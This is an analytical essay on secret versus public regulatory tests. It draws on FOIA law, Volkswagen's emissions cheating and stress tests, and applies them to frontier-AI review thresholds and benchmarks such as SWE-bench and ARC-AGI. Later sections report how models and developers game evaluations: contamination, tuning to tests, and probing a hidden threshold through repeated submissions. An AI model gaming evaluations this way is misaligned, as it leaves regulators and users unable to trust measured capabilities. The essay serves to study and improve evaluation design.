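None of these regulators hides from a firm whether it is covered or what it must show. The FAA even told cleared manufacturers how much explosive their machines had to detect, although a leak could have helped a bomber. The Fed came closest to judging firms by a secret standard, but it has now agreed to publish its stress-test models.

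The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 is unusual by comparison because it can leave a developer unsure whether its model is covered. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Officials therefore decide which developers, if any, learn whether their models are covered.

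### The duty to publish

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires agencies to publish some information without a request, as well as to release records on request. An agency must print its general rules and policies in the Federal Register and describe its procedures there, including informal ones. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Freedom of Information Act* (2011) summarises the consequence of not doing so: the unpublished matter can't bind people who lacked "actual and timely notice". Agencies must also make available their final opinions in individual cases, the policies they have adopted and any staff manuals that affect the public.

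The exception for actual notice matters when an agency deals with only a few companies. If it hands a new rule to five large developers and never publishes it, FOIA's penalty for failing to publish wouldn't protect those five, because they have read the rule. It would protect a sixth developer that had never seen the rule, but that company might have to prove that the secrecy hurt it. Courts have rejected claims from people who couldn't show that publication would have let them take "an alternative course of conduct", according to FindLaw's *Freedom of Information Act Guide* (1998).

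Courts have also developed a doctrine against "secret law", which stops an agency from deciding cases under principles that it keeps to itself. The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). The retailer had asked the National Labor Relations Board for memos in which the board's general counsel explained whether to pursue complaints against employers and unions. The Supreme Court held that the board had to release memos explaining a decision not to pursue a complaint, because that decision ended the matter and made the memo a final opinion. Memos explaining a decision to go ahead could stay confidential as part of a lawyer's preparation for a case that was only starting. The Court reasoned that the public is "vitally concerned with the reasons" behind a policy that an agency has actually adopted (Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*).

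An agency can't always avoid the doctrine by calling its views advice. In 1997 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ordered the tax authority to disclose memos its lawyers had sent to field staff. The memos didn't bind the officials who made the final decisions, but they stated the agency's legal position. The Department of Justice called the ruling "troubling" and suggested that it might apply only to the unusual facts of that case.

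The same court, the D.C. Circuit, limited what the FAA must disclose in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023). Flyers Rights, a passenger group, wanted the documents behind the FAA's decision to let the 737 MAX fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. The group argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become part of the law, and the judges disagreed. The FAA publishes some methods that any manufacturer may use, but Boeing had developed the disputed ones for the MAX, and no regulation required the FAA to accept them for any other aircraft.

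By this reasoning, a test that an AI developer designed for its own model could stay private, but one that the government used to judge every developer would look much more like law. The distinction could become unclear if officials accepted one company's private method and then expected others to match it.

The ruling also left outsiders with little to check, even though six aviation safety experts had supported the group. Boeing argued that even tables of contents would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from a secret, but the FAA persuaded the court that the remaining fragments would be meaningless. The court also let the FAA withhold its own comments where they would have revealed Boeing's information. A whole document can therefore stay private because part of it is legitimately secret, so it helps if a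 regulator keeps its criteria in a separate document from its notes on a company's product.

### What agencies may withhold

FOIA's nine exemptions also apply to its publication duties, so an agency doesn't have to print a properly classified rule in the Federal Register. Several exemptions fit the kinds of secret described above, but each has its own conditions.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information that an agency obtains from someone outside the government. Companies generally used to have to show that releasing information they were required to submit would cause substantial competitive harm, or that withholding it served certain government interests. The Supreme Court dropped the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual shops earned from food stamps. It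 was enough that the shops kept the figures private and the government had assured them of confidentiality. The Court left open whether such an assurance is always necessary.

The change makes it easier for a company to hide safety information as well as formulas. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) points out that documents companies submit can reveal health risks and show whether agencies are doing their jobs, and cites Boeing's submissions on the MAX as one example. An AI developer that gives the government its test results in confidence could probably use the exemption too. But the exemption wouldn't cover a threshold that the NSA devised itself, because it didn't come from a company.

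Exemption 1 covers classified information and is the government's strongest legal basis for keeping such a threshold secret. To classify information, officials must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and the information must fall into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems related to national security. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, the government can generally classify a document even after someone has requested it.

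Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The TSA used it to withhold sensitive security information, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in the agency's favour in 2023 (Department of Justice's *Magassa v. TSA*). Exemption 8 covers reports on the examination and condition of banks, but there is no equivalent for AI developers. Congress could give confidential ratings of AI models similar protection by passing a law that keeps them secret, but the law would have to cite Exemption 3 explicitly.

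Exemption 7(E) lets the government withhold investigative techniques, as well as guidelines that could help people evade the law. Courts have applied it to the way the government selects people for watch lists. Those criteria are a secret rule about who is covered, but they serve a different purpose from a threshold for AI models. Watch-list criteria aren't meant for terrorists to comply with, whereas a developer needs to know when its model requires review so that it can submit the model.

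### When publication could help people evade the law

Agencies once had a broader exemption for material that could help people get around the law, but they lost it in a case against the Navy. Glen Milner, a local activist, had asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion could reach from the munitions the Navy stored on Indian Island, in Puget Sound near Seattle. The Navy refused because an attacker could use them to choose a target.

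The Navy relied on Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit had read this to cover documents that were mainly internal, if releasing them would significantly risk helping people evade the law. Other courts adopted the same reading, and agencies relied on it for thirty years. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected it. They held that "personnel" refers to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, so the exemption does not cover a map of a possible explosion.

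The Court accepted that the Navy had a strong security interest. It suggested that the Navy might classify the material, use another statute or rely on the law-enforcement exemption, and that the government could ask Congress for a new exemption if none of these worked. Milner won the case, but the Navy never released all the records he wanted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, although he spent more than eight years trying to get them.

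After *Milner*, an agency can't withhold an AI test just because developers might train their models to pass it. FOIA has no specific exemption for test questions, so the agency would have to show that an existing exemption covers the test. Exemption 7 applies only to information compiled for law enforcement. Justice Alito argued in *Milner* that law enforcement includes work to prevent crime and maintain security, so the exemption might cover some cyber testing. It is harder to see how it would cover a general test of whether a model gives reliable answers.

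### Do these duties reach a voluntary framework?

The executive order forbids officials from reading it as permission to create mandatory licensing. It also gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer can't sue merely because officials departed from the order, for example by keeping a model longer than the 30 days it allows.

The duty to invite public comment is also weak here. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires agencies to consult the public before they adopt new rules, but it exempts military functions and general statements of policy. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so the government could invoke the military exception. It could also argue that a voluntary framework is only a statement of policy.

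FOIA's publication duties cover more because they include informal procedures. The order calls for a framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered, which sounds like such a procedure. But FOIA's usual penalty isn't much help here, since companies are already free to ignore the framework.

The secret-law doctrine is less certain. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that whether a document is final depends on its legal consequences, not its practical ones. The government could argue that a voluntary review has no legal consequences. It could also cite a 2001 case in which the D.C. Circuit decided that the report of a voluntary internal investigation wasn't a final opinion. However, the 2001 decision also treated an action as final if it has "the practical effect of disposing of a matter", and the NSA director's decision that a model is covered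 arguably has that effect. The tax case also shows that advice can count as secret law without binding anyone.

Where the documents are held also matters, because FOIA doesn't apply to the president's personal staff or to some White House advisory offices. The order gives the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which are all subject to FOIA. Protect Democracy's lawsuit could lead a court to answer some of these questions. Even if the court decided that the framework was the kind of document agencies must publish, the government could still withhold any properly classified parts.

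A voluntary framework can also have "mandatory implications", as the law firm Ropes & Gray put it in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government can use binding powers alongside the framework, such as the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. The government would face a separate legal problem if it fined a developer for crossing a line that the developer couldn't have known about. In 1995, the D.C. Circuit cancelled a $25,000 environmental fine against General Electric because the agency hadn't given the company fair warning of how it interpreted its own rules, even though the court accepted that the interpretation was permissible.

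### Public thresholds in export control

Export controls are the closest precedent for telling companies what the law requires while keeping security information secret. De Mooy cites them for their public thresholds and classified assessment methods. An exporter can work out whether it must apply for a licence without knowing what intelligence agencies can decrypt or what they suspect about a customer.

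Public limits encourage companies to design around them. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. It was legal to export and still useful for training AI models. A year later the government dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened the rules.

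A secret limit would have made the A800 harder to design, but Nvidia wouldn't have known which of its ordinary chips it could sell. Because the limits were public, outsiders could see how the A800 stayed within them and could criticise the rule as well as the company. AI models are harder to regulate with limits like these, because Nvidia chooses how fast its chips exchange data, while a developer can't choose in advance everything its model will be able to do.

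### When the threshold itself is sensitive

Publishing a threshold can reveal the information it is meant to protect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the cyber benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that it also keeps the benchmark from the public, many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies, and possibly the developers' own staff if they lack clearance.

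The US government faced a similar problem with encryption. In 1992 it began giving quick export approval to certain software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Foreign customers could guess that American intelligence agencies could break such keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same machines up to 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years. The limit therefore revealed important information about what encryption the government would let out of the country, but software companies had to know the limit to follow it.

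Suppose the government's monitoring systems reliably notice an intruder after one hour, so the government decides to review any AI model that can break into a particular test network in less than an hour. If it published that threshold, attackers would learn how fast they needed to be to avoid detection.

The government could avoid this by publishing a broader rule that doesn't depend on its monitoring. For example, it could review every model that can break into a typical company network without human help, however long the model takes. It could then run the one-hour test in secret and use the result to decide what safeguards to ask for. If six of ten new models met the public definition and only two passed the one-hour test, the government would conduct four extra reviews. The developers of those four models would lose some time, but all ten developers would know in advance which abilities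 lead to a review.

The government could also tell the developers' cleared employees about the one-hour mark, as the FAA did with explosives. That would help the largest companies most. A small open-source group may have nobody with a clearance, so it would still depend on the public definition.

The threshold may not stay secret for long. If the government restricts a model that needs 40 minutes and allows one that needs 90, anyone who later measures both can guess that the threshold is somewhere in between. A developer could find it faster by submitting slightly different versions of a model. If there were 100 possible thresholds, seven decisions would be enough to find the right one, because each decision can halve the remaining range. The government could limit repeat submissions, but it couldn't stop people from comparing models after their release.

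Somebody outside the agency also needs to check that the part it keeps secret is really sensitive. FOIA's exemptions don't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress (Environmental Law Reporter's *Freedom of Information Act*), so cleared members and staff of the relevant committees could compare the public definition with the secret threshold. If the definition missed models that can break in within an hour, they could press the agency to broaden it without revealing the one-hour threshold to anyone else.

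## Should the firm being tested know the test in advance?

A firm that knows exactly what the regulator will check can fix only those things, like a learner driver who practises only the test route. But keeping the test secret doesn't always make a firm fix more, and sometimes it leads the firm to fix nothing.

### When surprise works

The economist Edward Lazear compared school exams with speed traps in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). Police can't watch every road. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep their positions secret, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time they save.

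The same reasoning applies to a safety regulator. Suppose a product has ten hazards, each of which costs the firm $1 million to fix. The regulator has time to test for two, and it fines the firm for each hazard it finds unfixed.

| Penalty per failed item | Regulator announces the two hazards | Regulator picks two in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Firm fixes 2 | Firm fixes all 10 |
| 4 | Firm fixes 2 | Firm fixes none |

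When the regulator announces the two hazards, the firm fixes them because either fine would cost more than the repair. When the regulator picks them in secret, each hazard has a 20% chance of coming up. With a penalty of 6, leaving a hazard alone costs the firm an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so it is cheaper to fix all ten. With a penalty of 4, the average cost is only 0.8, and the firm saves money by fixing none. Under a secret test, the firm fixes a hazard only if

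chance of testing it × penalty > cost of fixing it

Here the penalty has to exceed 5. A regulator that can't raise its fines could test more hazards instead. If it tested five of the ten, any penalty above 2 would be enough.

The regulator could also publish a list that is longer than the test. If the penalty is 4 and the regulator says it will test two of seven named hazards, each of the seven has a 2 in 7 chance of being tested. The expected penalty for ignoring one is then 1.14, so the firm fixes all seven. It would fix only two if it knew the whole test, and none if any of the ten hazards could come up. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) found something similar in policing: officers who want to minimise crime can do better with occasional bursts of heavy enforcement than with constant light enforcement.

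Lazear concluded that teachers should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what is on the test. Regulators may face the same choice with small firms. If a firm had to pay 3 for each repair, it would ignore a secret test even with a penalty of 6, but it would still fix two hazards announced in advance.

Approval before sale differs a little because a single failure can keep the whole product off the market. In the example, a firm that must pass both secret items before it can sell its product will fix all ten hazards if refusal would cost it more than 10. Refusal is likely to cost that much for an airliner, but it costs very little if the firm can repair whatever it failed and try again the next day.

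### What if the regulator's own measurements are unreliable?

A bank regulator has a harder job than Lazear's police, who can tell whether a car is speeding. The regulator has to estimate how much a loan would be worth in a crisis that hasn't happened. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, study whether the regulator should reveal its estimates to banks, the question behind the Fed's dispute over its stress-test models.

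They imagine a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because it doesn't bear the full social cost of a crisis. Society is better off with the risky asset only if it would hold enough of its value in a crisis. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows beforehand. If it fails, it has to give up the asset and suffers a further cost, such as a fall in its share price.

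If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys any asset that will pass, even one it knows to be bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess its chance p of passing, and it buys the asset only if

p × gain from the asset > (1 − p) × cost of failing

Suppose the bank gains 1 if it passes and loses 3 if it fails. It then needs at least a 75% chance of passing to justify buying an asset. If a bad asset would pass 30% of the time and a good one 70% of the time, the bank buys neither, so secrecy deters the good investment as well as the bad one.

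Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about rules has this effect on real banks. Leitner and Williams cite research suggesting that banks cut mortgage lending while they waited to learn how regulators would treat certain mortgages.

The regulator may be able to solve this problem by making the test easier. Suppose a lower pass mark raises the good asset's chance of passing to 80% and the bad one's to 45%. The bank now buys the good asset and still avoids the bad one. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, keeping its estimates secret is always better than revealing them all.

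Full disclosure can be better if the pass mark is fixed at a level that makes banks too cautious, or if the regulator has to use one pass mark for banks that differ widely. In the example, no single mark suits both a bank that would lose only 0.5 by failing and a bank that would lose 9. At the lower mark, the first bank would buy the bad asset too, since it needs just a one in three chance of passing. The second needs a 90% chance and would buy neither asset.

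The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. Suppose its estimates are spread evenly from 1 to 100 and an asset needs more than 50 to pass. If the pass mark is fixed and banks are too cautious, the regulator could warn them about any asset that scores 30 or less. A bank that receives no warning then knows its chance of passing has risen from 50% to 50 in 70, or 71%, before it takes account of its own information. If banks are too reckless, the regulator could instead approve assets that score above 80 in advance. A bank that receives no approval knows its chance has fallen to 30 in 80, or 37.5%, and becomes more careful. But banks will buy the approved assets even when they know the regulator's model has overvalued them.

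In the published version of their paper, Leitner and Williams (2023) say that some disclosure may be best if, for example, banks have a high appetite for risk. If failing the test would hurt a bank badly, an easy test and complete secrecy work better. Penalties matter here, as in Lazear's model. A regulator that could set any penalty it liked for failing could reveal nothing about the test, pass almost every bank and still get nearly the investment it wanted.

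The proof that secrecy beats full disclosure is a weaker guide to practice than it sounds. The Fed applies the same basic minimum to banks with very different businesses, so one of the proof's exceptions may well apply. The model also treats the quality of the regulator's estimates as fixed, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of disclosure expect, which is that outsiders will find mistakes and the Fed will correct them. Partial disclosure can also be gamed. Leitner and Williams warn that sample loan portfolios of the kind the Fed began publishing in 2019 could become benchmarks that too many banks copy.

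### How Volkswagen beat a published test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest case of a company exploiting a test it knew in advance. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage people's lungs. When they and their managers realised they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, they decided to cheat. They wrote software that recognised the "standard published drive cycles", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

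Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, citing the regulator's notice of violation, reported that Volkswagen's software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the federal test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal standard.

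Volkswagen's conduct was worse than the gaming in Lazear's model. The firm with ten hazards at least fixes the two that the regulator announces, which benefits its customers. Volkswagen's cars met the NOx standard in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

A small university project exposed the difference. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars in ordinary traffic. The award was about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers attached portable instruments to the cars and drove them on motorways, through Californian cities and over hills near Los Angeles.

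Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) found in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx on these routes and another 5 to 20 times. Both had stayed below the limit on the official cycle at a Californian government laboratory. Cold engines couldn't explain the gap, since the road tests began with warm engines. The third car generally met the standard on the road, except in the hills, where it exceeded the limit about tenfold. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles. They didn't name the manufacturers, but the university later confirmed that the two dirtiest cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015).

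California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while the company's employees blamed innocent technical faults. The EPA formally accused the company in September 2015, and within days Volkswagen admitted that 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software (Fortune (2015)). About 590,000 of those cars were in the United States. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion.

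Lazear's inequality helps explain why the threat of such penalties didn't deter Volkswagen. The $4.3 billion was about $7,300 for each affected car in the United States. If Volkswagen had put the risk of discovery at 2%, the expected penalty would have been about $146 a car. A low estimate of that risk would have been reasonable as long as regulators relied on the published test cycle.

The EPA responded by making part of its testing unpredictable. A week after accusing Volkswagen, it told manufacturers that, in addition to running the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably be expected to meet in normal use (Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*). Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's transport office, said manufacturers didn't need to know what the new tests were (Cook (2015), in *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures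 Amid VW Scandal*). The emission limits and the legal ban on software that defeats pollution controls remained public.

### From the laboratory to the road

Cars from other manufacturers also did much worse on the road. Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues (2014), in *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars*, combined measurements from 15 diesel cars made by six manufacturers, including the three that West Virginia University had tested. The cars covered more than 6,400 kilometres in 97 trips. On average they emitted 7.1 times the NOx that Europe's newest standard, Euro 6, allowed. The best car just met the limit, and the worst emitted 25 times the limit.

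Much of the pollution came in bursts of a few seconds, when a driver accelerated up a motorway ramp or pulled away from a standstill. Most of this was normal driving. Europe had cut its laboratory limit for NOx from diesel cars by 68% over two rounds of standards, but several studies found that emissions on the road had risen. The stricter limits had mostly encouraged manufacturers to tune their engines more closely to the test.

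These results don't show that every manufacturer wrote software like Volkswagen's, because an engine designed for the gentle speeds of the European test could pollute more on a steep hill without any software to detect the test. The 15 cars also weren't a random sample. But a later study of 11 large vehicle markets found the same kind of gap. In real use, light diesel vehicles, including cars, emitted an average of 2.3 times the NOx limit, and heavy diesel vehicles emitted 1.45 times the limit (ICCT).

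The European Union had begun planning road tests before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required new car models to pass one. The car carries portable instruments through ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes, with roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways. The rules set ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude but don't prescribe one route, so the manufacturer can't build a car that detects the route.

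The pass mark is public. It is the laboratory limit multiplied by a published factor, which was originally meant to allow for errors in the portable instruments and to give manufacturers time to adapt. For diesel cars the first factor was 2.1, which raised the limit from 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre to 168. The EU later reduced the factor.

Manufacturers can still exploit conditions outside a published test range. If the test never takes place below a certain temperature, for example, a manufacturer could weaken the pollution controls on colder days. Grundler told the European Parliament in 2016 that the new EU rules were far from enough, and that regulators also needed to test cars already in use and have the power to punish cheating (Fortune (2016)).

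### Secret questions and public criteria

The case for surprise applies to test items, such as the road where police will wait or the route a car will drive, but not to the criteria the firm must meet. Car makers know how much NOx the law allows, and drivers in Lazear's model know the speed limit. Leitner and Williams go further and let the regulator hide how it values an asset, but their banks still know the pass mark and that the regulator is estimating losses in a crisis.

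Secret criteria can destroy the incentive that secret items create. The firm with ten hazards and a penalty of 6 fixed all ten because it knew what they were. Suppose instead that the product has 50 features that might count as hazards, and the regulator won't say which ten it cares about. As far as the firm knows, each feature has a 2 in 50 chance of coming up, so ignoring one costs an average of only 0.24. Fixing a feature still costs 1, so the firm fixes nothing. The penalty would have to exceed 25 before the firm fixed anything, and it would then spend 50 to remove ten hazards.

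Public criteria also let outsiders do some of the regulator's checking. Because the legal NOx limit was public, Thompson and colleagues could show that two cars exceeded it by measuring their exhaust. If the limit had been secret, they could have reported only how much NOx the cars produced.

For frontier AI, this reasoning supports hiding the exact network that a model must try to break into, especially since a developer could otherwise train the model on it. It doesn't support hiding which abilities will trigger a review, so a secret cyber threshold would have to be justified by the danger that publishing it would help attackers.

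A published criterion as vague as "the model must be safe" would still leave a developer guessing among the 50 features. The broader rule suggested earlier, about breaking into a typical company network without human help, covers a class of tests, so the regulator can choose a new network each time.

### Who checks a hidden test?

A hidden test can also conceal bad judgement by the examiner. The answer key may be wrong, or officials may mark one firm more strictly than another. If a firm fails without seeing the questions, neither the firm nor outsiders can tell whether its product is dangerous or the test is flawed.

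An American school exam shows how easily experts can miss a mistake. In 1980 hundreds of thousands of pupils were asked how many faces would remain visible if two particular pyramids were joined together. The official answer was seven, but Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. When the examiners released the questions and answers, he showed that five was correct because some of the faces line up and merge. The examiners raised about 240,000 pupils' marks.

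Lowen could do this because the examiners had retired the question. A safety regulator could retire test items too, but if it had 200 and released 50 a year, it would have to pay for 50 new ones every year. Firms can also learn from released items what kind of question to expect. That does little harm if the new items test the same abilities in different settings, but it defeats the purpose of replacing items if the new ones are the old ones with the numbers changed.

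An independent auditor with the right clearance could privately check items too dangerous to release. The regulator could give the auditor a sealed copy of the test and the marking scheme before the firm sits it, so that officials couldn't quietly change either afterwards. The auditor could then re-mark a sample of the answers. If 10% of the regulator's judgements were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain at least one mistake about 88% of the time.

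Hidden test items also complicate the independent appeal that De Mooy wants for AI developers. To argue its case properly, a firm may have to see the items it failed, under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator would then have to stop using those items for that firm. Appeals will mostly correct tests that are too harsh, because a firm that passes by mistake has no reason to complain. Auditors therefore need to check passes as well as failures, including by retesting some approved products under conditions the firm didn't expect.

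## Can the tests for AI models be made public?

Test makers can publish what an AI test measures, how they score it and some sample questions, but they have good reasons to keep the questions behind official scores secret. One reason, specific to AI, is that developers train models on vast amounts of text and code from the internet, so a test posted online may end up in the training data with its answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident because no developer reads all its training data.

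Developers can also deliberately tune a model to a test, much as the drivers in Lazear's model slow down only where they know the police are waiting. A developer wants a high score on a test of coding but a low one on a test of helping with cyberattacks. On a test like the second, contamination could make a model look more dangerous than it is, while tuning could make it look safer.

Some test items could also help people do harm. A test of whether a model refuses the request "How do I make a bomb?" can be public because the request contains no dangerous information. But to find out whether a model can solve a difficult problem in weapons development, testers need a realistic problem and a correct answer to mark against. That answer could help somebody build a weapon, so it would be unsafe to publish even after the item was retired.

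### Two public coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it, then writes its own repair. Automatic tests, which the model doesn't see, check whether the repair works and has broken anything else. The original code, repairs and tests are on the internet.

OpenAI released the 500 problems in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes using one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, so their training data had included at least part of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that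 OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests rejected correct repairs because the model had not guessed the name the original programmer had given a function. Others checked for repairs that the description hadn't requested. The faulty problems make up about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for improvement without passing faulty tests.

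OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken.

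The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests would accept an incomplete repair. In other cases, a model may have guessed a missing detail or remembered it from training. OpenAI had also found some contamination in this benchmark, though less than in the old one.

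Publication spoiled these tests, but it also let outsiders find the faults, many of which experts had missed. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500 used. After its own review, the research organisation Epoch AI now rates the test "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

It also matters who inspects the tests. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that its own model tended to fail, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss ones that were too lenient. Banks have a similar incentive to look for excessive strictness when they study the Fed's models. In the second audit, OpenAI looked for both kinds of fault, and the engineers decided that the main problem with 9.4% of all the tasks was a test that let incomplete work pass.

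OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, although it admits they take a lot of resources. Whoever writes them would also have to pay for some of the checking that outsiders did on the public tests.

### ARC Prize's public and hidden puzzles

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, publishes some of its test items and hides others. In its ARC-AGI-2 test, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The test has a large collection of public training puzzles and three evaluation sets.

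| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them | What ARC Prize uses them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 120 | Anyone | Research and self-testing |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, though it sends them to companies' servers during tests | Official scores for commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted parties | Final results of its competition |

To test most commercial models, ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the developer's computers. It requires the developer to agree not to keep them, but acknowledges that some may leak over time, so it calls the set "semi-private". Competitors instead submit their programs to Kaggle, a contest platform, where the organisers can run them on the private puzzles.

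ARC Prize publishes its testing software, the settings it uses for each model, and models' answers to the public puzzles. It releases official scores within 30 days of a model's public release, or of the end of testing if the model is already public. AI companies help fund the organisation, but they can't see the hidden puzzles in advance or delay a result. Three outside academics review the methods, but not each score.

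The hidden set can reveal differences between systems that don't show up on the public one. In 2024, one system scored 42% on the public puzzles of the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test and 43% on the semi-private ones, while another fell from 39% to 17%, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The public puzzles were easier, so a drop didn't prove that a system had been tuned to them. Three ordinary language models also lost between a third and nearly half of their scores, though the system that fell to 17% lost more than half.

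For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize now accepts a new score from an outside developer only if the results on the public and semi-private sets are within three percentage points of each other. This is a strict limit for such small sets. If both sets were random samples of 120 puzzles, a system that could solve 75% of such puzzles would get scores that differed by four or five points on average, just by chance. ARC Prize reduces this problem by matching the difficulty of the sets, but the limit could still lead it to reject an honest developer's score.

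Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports a score of 76.1% on the public puzzles and an official 72.9% on the semi-private ones. Land attributes part of the gap to the steps taken to keep the semi-private puzzles secret. That test used OpenAI's service in a mode that stores no data, which also turned off the model's ability to use tools. A regulator that protects its test items this way may therefore test a slightly different product from the one people use.

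### Why hidden tests wear out

Developers can learn something from every score, even if they never see the questions. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each able to solve half of all puzzles of a certain kind. On a hidden set of 120, the typical error from luck is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

If the developer submits all ten and reports the best result, that result will average about 57%. With 100 versions, it would average about 61%, although no version is better than the others. This assumes that each version's luck is independent, so the effect would be smaller for versions that make the same mistakes.

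*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, an average of more than ten per team. ARC Prize showed teams their semi-private scores during the contest but used the private puzzles only once, after it closed. A team that chose an entry whose high semi-private score was partly luck could not expect the same luck on new puzzles. A regulator could similarly let developers practise on one hidden set of tests and keep another for the decision.

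Models can also learn what a type of test looks like without seeing the hidden items. ARC's software represents colours by numbers, such as 3 for green. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model only the numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote about "Green (3)". Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether Google had intended this, or how much it had raised the score.

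*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes ARC Prize's newest test, recommends making the hidden tasks different in kind from any public examples. Otherwise a model that has practised on enough similar tasks may do well without having the ability ARC is trying to measure, which is handling new tasks. The disadvantage is that developers then learn less from the public examples about what to expect.

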